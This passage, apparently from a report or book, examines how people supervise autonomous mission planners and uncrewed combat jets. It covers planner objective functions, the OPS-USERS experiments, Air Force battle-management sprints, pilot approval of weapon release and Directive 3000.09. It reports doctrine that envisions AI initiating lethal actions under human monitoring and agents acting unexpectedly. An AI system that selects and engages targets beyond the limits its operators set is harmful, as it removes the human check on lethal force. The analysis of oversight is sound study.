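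Suppose a planner has found two routes for a supply flight. (The numbers are illustrative.) Route A takes 30 minutes, with a 4% chance of losing the aircraft. Route B takes 42 minutes, with a 1% chance. The planner picks the route with the lower cost, where

cost = minutes + k × probability of loss

and k is a number that the designers chose.

| k | Cost of route A | Cost of route B | Planner's choice |
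|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 + 8 = 38 | 42 + 2 = 44 | A |
| 400 | 30 + 16 = 46 | 42 + 4 = 46 | Tie |
| 600 | 30 + 24 = 54 | 42 + 6 = 48 | B |

The planner chooses route A when k is below 400 and route B when k is above it. Route B takes 12 minutes longer and removes three percentage points of risk, so at k = 400 avoiding one percentage point of risk is worth exactly 4 extra minutes. An operator who taps a destination may never see k. Whichever route the aircraft takes, the operator has accepted someone else's judgement about whether avoiding a percentage point of risk is worth more than 4 minutes.

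No single value of k suits every flight. When a helicopter with no one aboard is carrying blood to a casualty, 12 minutes may matter more than three percentage points of risk to the aircraft. When it is carrying soldiers and there is no hurry, most commanders would want route B. A planner with a fixed k would choose the same route for both flights.

A hard constraint could also change the result. If commanders ruled out any route with a risk above 2%, the planner would discard route A before scoring it, even if route B took three hours.

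Small errors in the threat data can change the planner's choice when the scores are close. With k at 500, the planner chooses route B because it costs 47 and route A costs 50. If the true risk on route A is 3% rather than 4%, its cost is only 45 and the planner has picked the wrong route. That extra percentage point may come from a report of an enemy position that is several hours old, and a display that shows only the winning route gives the operator no sign that the choice was close.

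### Searching for the best plan

One vehicle can carry out ten tasks in more than 3.6 million different orders, so planners need ways to avoid scoring every plan.

*Graph search* treats the map as a network of points joined by legs, each with a weight such as travel time. Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic version, always extends the partial route with the lowest total weight. When that route reaches the destination, the search can stop, because every other route already has a total at least as high. OPS-USERS uses this method to find the quickest path when a vehicle has to go straight to its next task.

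*Mixed-integer optimisation* suits problems that combine yes-or-no choices, such as whether aircraft 2 takes task 5, with quantities such as speed or arrival time. The designers write the problem as equations and inequalities. A solver discards whole groups of plans by showing that even the best plan in each group could not score better than one it has already found. The solver can prove that a plan is the best available under the formula, but the proof may take too long when there are many vehicles and tasks.

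*Auctions* divide tasks among vehicles that each do their own planning. OPS-USERS uses one called the consensus-based bundle algorithm. For example, two drones might have to photograph a bridge and a ford. Each task earns 100 points, minus one for every minute before a drone arrives. Drone 1 can reach the bridge in 10 minutes and the ford 5 minutes later. Drone 2 can reach the ford in 12 minutes and the bridge 5 minutes later.

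1. Each drone makes a plan for itself, starting with the task that adds most to its score. Its bid for a task is the number of points that the task adds. Drone 1 bids 90 for the bridge and 85 for the ford, while drone 2 bids 88 for the ford and 83 for the bridge.
2. The drones exchange bids, and the higher bidder keeps the task. Drone 1 gets the bridge and drone 2 gets the ford.
3. A drone that loses a task drops it, along with anything it added to its plan afterwards, because the value of those later tasks may have depended on the lost one.
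4. The drones fill the gaps in their plans and bid again until no two of them claim the same task. In this example, one round is enough.

Neither drone needs to know where the other is. The team has no central computer whose failure would stop it, and the vehicles can carry on if they lose the ground station. In the MIT system, an auction for four vehicles and ten tasks took less than a second. The auction always ends without conflicting claims as long as any two vehicles can exchange messages, directly or through others. The resulting assignment is not necessarily the best one.

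### When something changes

The vehicles in OPS-USERS share their positions and update their plans once a second. They can swap tasks among themselves without human approval. The operator decides which tasks the team should carry out and must approve any change to that list, but does not choose which vehicle does each task.

When the ground station's software finds a plan that scores at least 10% better than the current one, a button flashes. Cummings and colleagues point out that without such a threshold, a planner will treat a plan that is 1% better as an improvement. The team could then keep changing course for gains too small to notice, and each proposal would add to the operator's workload.

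Frequent replanning also limits how far ahead the software can plan. The computation needed to find the best search path grows exponentially with the number of waypoints, so each vehicle planned only four waypoints ahead to finish within a second. A drone could therefore keep searching mediocre cells nearby while a more promising area farther away went unsearched.

### What people added to the search

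A person looking at the whole map can see that neglected corner and tell the planner to search it. To find out how much this helps, the MIT researchers had people supervise two surveillance drones, a boat and an armed drone through three ten-minute simulated missions. Participants could add search areas and change the list of tasks. For comparison, one operator ran 27 missions, accepting every plan and never adding a search area.

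| Measure | People guiding the planner, compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Targets found | Up to 50% more, and over 20% more at every replanning interval |
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with new plans every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Time keeping track of targets | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

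People helped most where the planner did not plan far enough ahead. They made no measurable difference to tracking, which needs fast and precise calculation about many moving objects, or to the task of positioning the armed drone, which had clear rules to follow.

Some of the human operators' advantage in searching may come from how the system replanned. Vehicles searched only when they had spare time between other tasks, and a longer interval between plans gave them more spare time. Without human help, the planner covered more ground as the interval grew, until people no longer improved its coverage. A better choice of interval might therefore have provided some of the benefit that people did, but probably not all of it, because people still found more targets at 120 seconds. They seem to have been better at judging which areas to revisit and which had not been covered.

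The 50% figure comes from a favourable sample. Of the 31 participants, the researchers compared only nine with the obedient operator. These nine had followed the instruction to look at new plans when prompted, and changed about a third of those plans. The other 22 ignored some or all of the prompts and performed significantly worse. The experiment shows what people can add when they work well with a planner, but an average operator would probably add less. The nine also played more video games than average and had no military experience, whereas participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles. This makes the result harder to apply to the people who would do the job.

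### Optimal and wrong

Looking further ahead would not fix every bad plan, because a planner accounts only for the factors its designers encoded. A plan can be optimal by those factors and still be wrong for the situation. Engineers call a planner *brittle* when it works well in the situations its designers expected and fails in others.

Suppose the planner in the route example scores only time and the risk of loss. It finds a quick, safe route up a valley where the operator knows a friendly patrol is hiding. The noise of a helicopter could draw attention to the patrol. The planner calculated correctly, but its score leaves out this risk, so a faster computer would only return the same route sooner. The operator could draw a no-fly zone around the valley, but would have to notice the problem in time.

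Adding every consideration in advance is difficult, partly because people do not always know how much weight they give each one. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and co-workers in which six people planned missions for several drones. In some versions, they could change the weights on target value, risk, missiles used, distance and time. Their instructions encouraged them to maximise target value and minimise time. The plans that did best on those two measures came from the version in which they could not change the weights.

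Participants explained afterwards that they had set their own tolerance for risk and considered other things besides time and value. They may have planned badly, or cared about something the scoring should have included. The experiment can't show which, because nobody had specified how much target value a given amount of risk was worth. Participants nevertheless gave their highest ratings to the version that gave them the most control over the weights, and trusted its plans more.

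### Letting the operator change the objective function

Forest's participants had up to 15 minutes to plan before a mission. Clare and colleagues modified OPS-USERS to test whether people could adjust the objective function during a mission. They recruited 30 students and researchers, whose average age was 21 and only one of whom had served in the military. Each supervised four vehicles searching for ten hidden targets in two 20-minute missions.

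The new objective function had five possible priorities: covering the most area, carrying out searches the operator requested, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. Ten people worked with the original, fixed objective function, another ten could select one priority at a time, and the remaining ten could select any combination. A selected priority had a weight of 1 and an unselected one had 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of zero when unselected, so that the planner would not plan an attack unless the operator asked for one.

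The *rules of engagement*, the orders on when people may use force, stayed the same throughout one mission. In the other, the orders changed every five minutes:

- At the start, cover as much area as possible and destroy nothing.
- After 5 minutes, search the south-east and south-west, track known targets second, and still destroy nothing.
- After 10 minutes, track all targets closely, then save fuel, then destroy hostile targets.
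- After 15 minutes, destroy all hostile targets.

Overall mission performance did not differ significantly among the groups, but other results did.

| Result | Fixed | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to priorities per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Targets found in the first 5 minutes, under changing orders | Fewer | Most | Fewer |
| Correcting a target's identity after new intelligence | Least accurate | More accurate | More accurate |
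| Own rating of performance and confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| People who broke the rules of engagement | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Choosing a single priority worked well when the orders had one main aim. In the first five minutes, when finding targets mattered most, the people who could choose only one priority found the most targets. It worked less well when the orders had several parts, because these people had to keep switching priorities. They made more than twice as many changes as those who could tick a combination, and four of the ten complained in writing about the restriction.

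The three people who destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the orders forbade it, were in the same group. The planner was not supposed to be able to do this alone, because an operator had to select destruction as the priority before it would plan an attack, and had to approve every launch.

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), the master's thesis behind the experiment, attributes the breaches to the single-priority restriction. The later paper lists inexperience, poor training and poor design as possible causes, though it also suggests that the extra switching gave people more chances to make a mistake. Three cases are too few to settle the matter. Even if the three versions were equally likely to produce a breach, all three rule-breakers would fall in the same group about 9% of the time.

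People who could combine priorities liked the system best and were more confident, but they did not get better overall results. The planner was still not easy for all of them to understand, and one wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things".

Participants in the experiment could switch a priority on or off, but they couldn't set a numerical weight such as k in the route example. The researchers avoided numerical settings because people who start from a given number tend to adjust it too little. They also left open whether a better fixed formula would have done as well as people changing the weights. The experiment was a mild test of brittleness, because the five priorities closely matched what the researchers measured and participants couldn't select a consideration that the designers had missed, such as the patrol in the valley.

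### Machine-made options for battle managers

The US Air Force has been testing similar ideas for decisions about whole groups of aircraft and weapons. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software companies spend two weeks building tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The tools propose options for a person to choose from.

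The first sprint addressed which actions against a target are possible, permissible and desirable. Aerospace America reports that average decision time fell by a factor of seven. It dates the sprint to June 2025, but the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* includes a photograph of it dated 8 April.

The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon system for a known target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as humans. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations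 were valid, and the department estimated that a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives a more cautious account from Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that ran the sprints. He recalled that the software generated ten options in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to generate three. But some of the software's options were not viable. In one example he gave, the software matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without accounting for cloud. Such brittleness could waste a missile. Claude expected later versions to include such factors, and blamed the lack of checks on the short preparation time.

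The published speeds do not agree. Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a 120-fold difference, but *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes the sprints' director, Col. John Ohlund, as saying that the machines were 16 times faster. The two officers may have been timing different things. Either way, the time to generate an option does not include the time a person needs to check it. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, so if 70% were valid, a battle manager would have about 90 invalid ones to avoid for each problem.

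In the third sprint, in September 2025, the tools had to produce complete courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software took less than a minute, while people typically took around 19. Of the best tool's options, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's.

That comparison favors the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Seven teams had built tools, but Henley gives a figure only for the best one. She also doesn't explain who judged the options or by what standard. The human figure is low for trained battle managers, perhaps because the task was unfamiliar or the marking was strict. One participant, First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good start.

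The simulation also did not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had overcome the problem with the infrared weapon. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News in *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools were "not perfect", though battle managers had said they would love to have them immediately.

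In May 2026 the Air Force joined tools from different companies into a chain. The first recommended what to do about a target, the next ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and the last added the supporting forces. Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team could complete five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour, the time a single tasking had taken a week earlier (Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). This is one person's estimate, and he had had a week of practice. Analysts were still working on the data when DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) appeared, though Ohlund said early trends resembled those of the previous sprints.

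Chaining planning tools together can save time, but it can also pass mistakes from one tool to the next. If each of three tools were right 90% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73% of the time. If an earlier tool chose the wrong weapon for a strike, the last tool might still add tankers and escorts, and the finished plan would look complete despite the error.

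In another two-week sprint, which the Air Force announced in September 2026, a member of the Space Force led a mixed crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports Frost's view that the workload data showed similar demands on both services, and that a well-designed team of people and machines can free some of an operator's attention. Operators may not use that attention to check the plan, since people often accept a bad plan even when they have time to examine it.

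## Uncrewed combat aircraft: what is delegated and what is reserved

The US Air Force delegates nearly all the flying of its uncrewed jets, the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), to software and reserves the decision to use a weapon for a person. As with a MATRIX Black Hawk, a person gives the task and software flies the aircraft. But the person directing a CCA may be a fighter pilot who is also flying another aircraft, the software may have learned its tactics by trial and error, and the jet will carry missiles.

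In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed one of these jets, an Anduril YFQ-44A, in flight. ExecutiveGov reports that the pilot sent broad tactical instructions and the jet's onboard software worked out how to carry them out. The jet manoeuvred and performed simulated combat tasks. The Air Force compared the pilot to a quarterback, the American football player who calls the plays. The pilot operated the jet but did not steer it, although the headline of Stassis (2026), *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, uses the word "controls". Neither account lists the instructions or mentions any that the software misinterpreted.

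In June 2026 the Air Force awarded CCA production contracts to Anduril and to General Atomics, which makes the YFQ-42A. It wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and 1,000 eventually. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) describes a multi-day exercise in which crews refuelled YFQ-44As, loaded them with inert air-to-air missiles and relaunched them. Anduril planned to fire live missiles later in the year. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that CCAs would join the Emerald Flag exercise. A YFQ-42A has also crashed, and a later section covers the accident.

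### From an order to a manoeuvre

Air Force officers call the pilot's instruction an *intent-based command* because it states what the pilot wants done but not how to do it. For example, a pilot might order the jet to guard the north side of a formation for 20 minutes, staying above 25,000 feet and inside a boundary on the map.

Two programs carry out the order. *Mission autonomy* interprets it by picking a patrol route, deciding where to point the radar and choosing a response if an unknown aircraft appears. *Flight autonomy* turns each choice into control-surface movements and engine power changes, and keeps the jet within its physical limits. Flight autonomy runs the inner two of the four loops of a flight. Mission autonomy runs the third and takes over parts of the fourth, such as deciding where to point the sensors.

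Anduril tested this division in February 2026 with its jet, Fury. According to Aerospace America, flight autonomy software flew the aircraft to a test area at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Hivemind, mission software from Shield AI, then took control and worked through a set of planned tasks. Later in the same flight, Anduril's own mission software took over and repeated them.

The arrangement lets the Air Force buy an aircraft from one company and its mission software from another. The test pilot Greg Search (2026) explains in *A Rulebook for Surprises* that, in theory, the same software could also fly several types of aircraft. However, two mission programs may respond differently to the same order, so a pilot who has learned how one patrols may misread the other, even if the aircraft and the display look the same.

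An order to a CCA may have to last longer than one to a helicopter. Search gives the example of a fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy, who has time for only one instruction every five minutes. An uncrewed jet flying at 480 knots covers 40 nautical miles in that time. The order must therefore still make sense in a situation the pilot has not seen, or the software must detect that it no longer does.

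The jet also has to report back. A pilot who sees it turn away needs to know whether it is chasing something, avoiding a threat or going home for fuel. The Air Force studied this problem at Eglin with the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet of roughly the size and layout of a CCA. Hodges, in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, reports that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two Valkyries in an air combat scenario. (Here too "controlled" means operated.)

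Maj. Trent McMullen, an F-15 pilot on the test team, gave a slightly different account at a 2026 conference that Aerospace America covered, describing two crewed fighters working with two Valkyries in total. Both accounts could be correct if the pilots took turns directing the same two Valkyries. The difference affects what the trial can show about workload, because two pilots sharing two uncrewed jets have an easier job than two pilots directing four.

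McMullen's team mainly wanted to learn how busy the pilots were and how well they followed the situation. It produced recommendations for the cockpit display, including how to show what the software plans to do next. McMullen said that creating the software agents had been easier than connecting them to old hardware and data links not designed for autonomy.

### When an unexpected turn may be right

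Sikorsky avoids machine learning for MATRIX's critical decisions because engineers can trace a rule that a person wrote. The Eglin team has flown both hand-written and learned software. In one-against-one intercepts beyond visual range, its agents ranged from scripted rules of thumb to *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network practises a task repeatedly in simulation and adjusts itself to score higher.

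A scripted agent might follow a rule such as "if an enemy aircraft comes within 30 miles, turn towards it", so an engineer can predict the turn by reading the rule. A trained agent instead learns from a scoring system written by engineers, which might award a point for every second in a good firing position and deduct 1,000 for being shot down. The agent may learn to turn away first and come back from below because that earned more points in simulation. Engineers have not programmed this manoeuvre and cannot find the reason for it by reading the code.

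Like a planner's objective function, the score leaves out whatever its designers forgot. Training adds another weakness, because the agent's behaviour also depends on the situations it practised. It may perform well in those and badly in a slightly different one. *Search* points out that the changes an agent handles badly need not be the ones people would consider difficult. An agent trained to support ground troops inside a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a strike mission than to the same support mission in an area of another shape.

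Search argues that operators have to get used to behaviour that is "both correct and unexpected". Suppose a patrol area loses one corner because another unit needs the airspace. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly, but the agent might start cutting across the area instead of following its edge, because it can cover more ground that way. An operator might think the software had failed, although the jet was still inside the boundary and doing what the order required.

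Pilots learn that when an aircraft does something unexpected, they should assume a malfunction and fix it, or fall back on limits they know are safe. This works for rule-based software, which should do only what its programmers intended. Search thinks that operators who apply this habit to trained agents will override good decisions under stress, and that the Air Force would then in effect be flying an ordinary drone after paying for autonomy. He wants a manual for commanding agents of any type, which a later section discusses.

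Search's own flight shows why the habit is hard to give up. In autumn 2025 he stood by to take control of a CCA if the agent flying it needed overriding. He doesn't name the aircraft, but his biography says he was the first Air Force pilot to operate a CCA, the YFQ-42A. The agent had to hold a height and speed and work out which way to turn to stay inside an area on the map. Search writes that a person or an ordinary autopilot would have found this easy.

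The aircraft made what he calls an inappropriate turn. He then commanded it to fly a heading that the team had planned in advance, to reduce the chance of another unexpected turn, which could have led to a mid-air collision. An order to fly a heading is much narrower than an order to stay in an area, so Search in effect took back the choice of path and left software to hold the aircraft on it.

Basic geometry shows how a simple boundary can catch an agent out. In a level turn, the radius is

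r = v² ÷ (g × tan b)

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and b is the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 4 km, so reversing course moves the aircraft about 8 km sideways. If it is flying parallel to a boundary 5 km to its right, a left turn keeps it inside and a right turn takes it out. (These figures are illustrative, since Search gives no speeds or distances.) An operator can check such a choice by drawing an arc on a map. No similar check exists for a trained agent's choice of tactics against an enemy.

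Search was probably right to intervene whether or not the turn was a mistake. Let p be the probability that a surprising action is wrong, C the cost of letting a wrong action continue, and V the value lost by stopping a right one. Overriding makes sense when

p × C > (1 − p) × V

On a test flight, stopping a good turn wastes a few minutes, while missing a bad one could cause a collision. If the harm from missing a bad turn (C) is 100 times the harm from stopping a good one (V), the operator should override whenever the probability that the turn is wrong (p) is above about 1%. In combat, interrupting a good manoeuvre might lead to the loss of an aircraft. If C and V are equal, the operator should override only when the action is more likely wrong than right. A pilot who learned to supervise on test flights may therefore intervene too often in combat.

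The argument for tolerating surprises needs better evidence. The only real surprise in Search's article was a bad turn, while the agent that sensibly cuts a corner is hypothetical. Stopping an agent only when it does something surprising would also miss errors that look normal. An agent that flies a neat patrol in the wrong area may not alarm anyone. To decide how much freedom to give an agent, the Air Force would need to know how often the agent's surprising actions turn out to be right, and nobody has published that figure.

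### Who decides on weapons

Search expects that agents will eventually handle a flight from engine start to the return to base, except for choosing targets and using weapons. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command described a similar division at the 2026 conference. He said the software can help identify threats and recommend an attack, but operators confirm that the target is hostile and authorise weapon release.

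| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Task, area and limits | Fighter pilot or ground operator |
| Route and tactics | Mission autonomy, though the operator can order a heading |
| Stability, speed and height | Flight autonomy, within the order |
| Finding and identifying a threat | Software can help and recommend |
| Confirming that the target is hostile | Operator |
| Releasing a weapon | Operator |

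At Eglin, McMullen's team built this division into its experiments. Agents, including those produced by deep reinforcement learning, had to request permission before taking a simulated shot. This is management by consent, so an agent could not fire if the pilot was too busy to respond.

The rule gives pilots practice in handling requests and lets the team test trained agents without letting them decide to fire. But the shots were simulated, so a wrong or slow approval harmed nobody. Aerospace America doesn't report how many requests the pilots refused or how long they took to answer. Those figures would help to show whether the pilots examined the requests before answering.

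Two trials outside the United States in 2025 divided the work between pilot and software differently. In Sweden, the aircraft maker Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and signalled when to fire. A pilot sat in the cockpit throughout and could feel each manoeuvre and check the fighter's displays before acting on the signal, whereas an F-22 pilot directing a YFQ-44A has to judge from a distance while also flying the F-22.

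In Australia that December, Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone with a real AIM-120 missile. A crewed Super Hornet tracked the target and shared the data, and an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar and command aircraft, gave the MQ-28 permission to fire. The trial showed that an uncrewed jet can fire using one aircraft's tracking data and another's approval, but it was a poor test of judgement because everyone involved knew in advance that the target was a drone.

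### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023), requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon uses force, but it does not require anyone to approve each shot. Borger described the policy more strictly, saying that it requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions.

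A commander could exercise judgement before take-off by choosing an area, a time limit and a type of target, and then let the weapon search. This reading fits another clause of the directive, which requires a weapon system to complete its engagements within the times, places and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or obtain more input from an operator before continuing. The clause would be largely unnecessary if an operator had to approve every engagement.

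Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It sets requirements that depend on whether an operator or the weapon system selects the target. Under the definitions quoted by DefenseScoop (2023), a *semi-autonomous* weapon system is intended to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon system can select and engage targets without further input once someone has activated it. It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it.

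Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Substantial changes to an approved weapon's algorithms, mission or expected targets can trigger a new review. This could apply to trained agents, whose behaviour may change when engineers retrain them.

A CCA that could fire only at targets an operator had selected would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the senior review. Adding a fully autonomous mode would generally make the review necessary. The directive also exempts some autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against materiel targets (equipment, not people) under an operator's supervision. A CCA could therefore, in principle, fire at an incoming missile without waiting for permission, and that use would not need the senior review. Other legal and safety reviews would still apply.

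The directive doesn't cover unarmed aircraft, so it doesn't apply to a MATRIX Black Hawk carrying water, no matter how many of the flight decisions its software makes.

Critics object mainly to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that human judgement is essential for complying with the laws of war, but thought the revision had missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The Arms Control Association also criticised the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate levels" unexplained. There is good reason not to set a single level for every weapon. A gun that protects a ship from missiles may have only seconds to fire at an obvious threat, whereas a jet hunting other aircraft near an airliner route needs much closer supervision. The Pentagon could still publish the level it expects for each kind of weapon.

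The directive's wording may already have changed, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system might meet that definition even if its operator could only veto a shot and did not have to approve it. By July a Senate panel had approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

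Pentagon planners have also considered moving away from requiring human consent. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine contrasts current practice, where a human initiates actions, with future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems, but also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

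A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. This is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing present practice and the doctrine a possible future. In that case, the rule that operators authorise every CCA shot rests more on current policy and test practice than on the wording of the 2023 directive, and no ban would prevent commanders from relaxing it.

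They would have a strong incentive to do so in a war against an enemy who can jam radio links. Requiring consent to fire protects people from a mistaken shot, but a jet that needs consent cannot fire while the enemy is jamming its link.

### Whether approval is a real decision

Software may have detected a target, classified it as hostile and ranked it above the others before the pilot sees a request to fire. The pilot then approves or rejects an attack on that one aircraft. Contacts that the software dismissed or ranked lower may not appear on the display. The pilot can therefore prevent an attack but may have little influence over which attacks the software proposes.

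In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the force may be making the lethal decision, although people think of the drone or missile as the autonomous weapon. Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs on a munition or directs one from elsewhere. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to rewriting them completely, but also sees the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a gap.

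Broadening the definition would bring more software under review, but it would not settle what counts as a human choice. Under the present definition, a weapon can still be semi-autonomous if software finds and prioritises possible targets, as long as an operator selects the one to attack. The definition does not specify how much the operator has to know, so a pilot who presses "yes" out of habit has formally selected a target, just like one who compares the request with other information.

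Even an accurate classifier can leave the pilot with a hard decision. Suppose software correctly flags 95% of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The chance that a flagged aircraft is not hostile depends on what proportion of the aircraft are hostile.

| Among 1,000 aircraft | 20 are hostile | 500 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft flagged | 19 | 475 |
| Other aircraft flagged | About 20 | 10 |
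| Share of requests that are wrong | About half | About 2% |

The software is equally accurate in both cases. A pilot who knows only that it is "95% accurate" would probably approve far too many requests in the first case. If the pilot also knows that friendly aircraft are returning through the area, or that an airline route crosses it, they can take into account information the classifier lacks.

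Approval is mainly valuable when the pilot can draw on information independent of the software, such as a briefing, a separate radar picture, or a report from another crew asked to look. If the only evidence is the software's label and confidence score, approval adds a delay but hardly any new information. The pilot could still refuse a request that broke the rules of engagement, such as one to fire outside the permitted area, because checking that doesn't require identifying the target again.

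The time an operator has to decide also matters, as the Patriot crews' 15-second veto showed. An operator with several minutes, an independent source of information and a safe way to delay the decision is in a much better position. Long-range air combat may sometimes allow this, but not when an enemy missile is already on its way.

Test teams could measure whether pilot approval catches errors by planting mistakes among the requests, such as a friendly aircraft labelled hostile, and comparing how often pilots approve right and wrong requests. If pilots approved 98% of the right requests and 90% of the wrong ones, they would stop only 10% of the mistakes. A high overall approval rate is not enough to show that pilots are missing errors, since the software may usually be right. The Eglin team already has the requests and simulated shots that such a test would need.

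The directive requires some of what an operator needs to make a real decision. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status, and show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. But a clear display can still show a wrong classification, and the pilot needs a reason to doubt the classification to catch the error.

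### Who answers for the result

If a pilot approves a shot that kills the wrong people, investigators will find a record of the approval. They may find it harder to reconstruct why the software classified the target as hostile, or which engineer chose the training data. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has warned that an operator in the pilot's position can become a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame for a failure that the operator had only limited control over.

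The argument applies when the pilot had no fair chance to make a better choice, for instance because the display hid the software's uncertainty or the pilot had only four seconds to respond. In such cases, requiring human approval could make matters worse by deciding in advance who will be blamed without making the shot any safer. The argument doesn't excuse a pilot who ignored a clear warning.

Military officers can reply that responsibility for an attack has never depended on who steers the weapon. A commander who orders an artillery barrage answers for it without aiming a gun. The directive follows the same principle, requiring people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and to obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. Defense Department personnel also remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. On this view, a commander who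 sends an untested agent into crowded airspace is responsible for that choice, even if the agent then manoeuvres in a way nobody expected.

This addresses the worry that nobody would be responsible, but it only partly addresses Elish's concern about who gets blamed in practice. Several people in a chain of command can be responsible on paper while an inquiry focuses on the last one to press a button. Commanders can also argue that they could not have foreseen what a trained agent would do, and this defence gets stronger as agents become harder to predict. It would be weak if tests had already shown how often the agent failed in similar conditions.

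The Air Force already places responsibility for one kind of risk, that of carrying and releasing weapons, above the operator. Col. Alec Spencer runs the office that decides which weapons an aircraft can safely carry and release. He told the 2026 conference that when combat units need an urgent answer, he wants engineers to describe the remaining risk plainly instead of trying to remove all of it. He then accepts that risk on behalf of the Air Force. If a missile hit the aircraft during release, investigators would know who had accepted the risk. The service could similarly require a named officer to accept an agent's known error rate, so that operators would answer only for the decisions left to them.

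Search, who would be among those blamed, wants written guidance on how far operators are responsible for an agent's behaviour as conditions change. He argues that without it, operators will have no reason to trust the agents or accept responsibility for them. McMullen wants to be able to ask an agent after a mission why it made a decision, as an instructor would ask a pilot. That may be difficult with a neural network, which can produce a record of what it did without an explanation that a person can check.

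Evidence about the people further up the chain is mixed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. The office surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different military AI project. Most had taken at least first steps towards the Pentagon's responsible-AI guidelines, but four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after it entered service.

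The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and the news account doesn't name CCAs among them. The Pentagon's responsible-AI office had also filled only three of its ten authorized positions. If developers don't monitor a system in service, the operator may be the first to discover that its performance has changed, possibly while supervising several aircraft.

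## How many aircraft one person can supervise

In 2007 the Predator and the Shadow, a smaller American reconnaissance drone, each needed a crew of two. The Pentagon wanted one person to supervise several aircraft instead. *Fan-out* is the number of vehicles one person can supervise without any of them waiting too long for the operator's attention. In experiments with aircraft and missiles, it has ranged from 1 to 16, largely because some vehicles can operate without human input for much longer than others.

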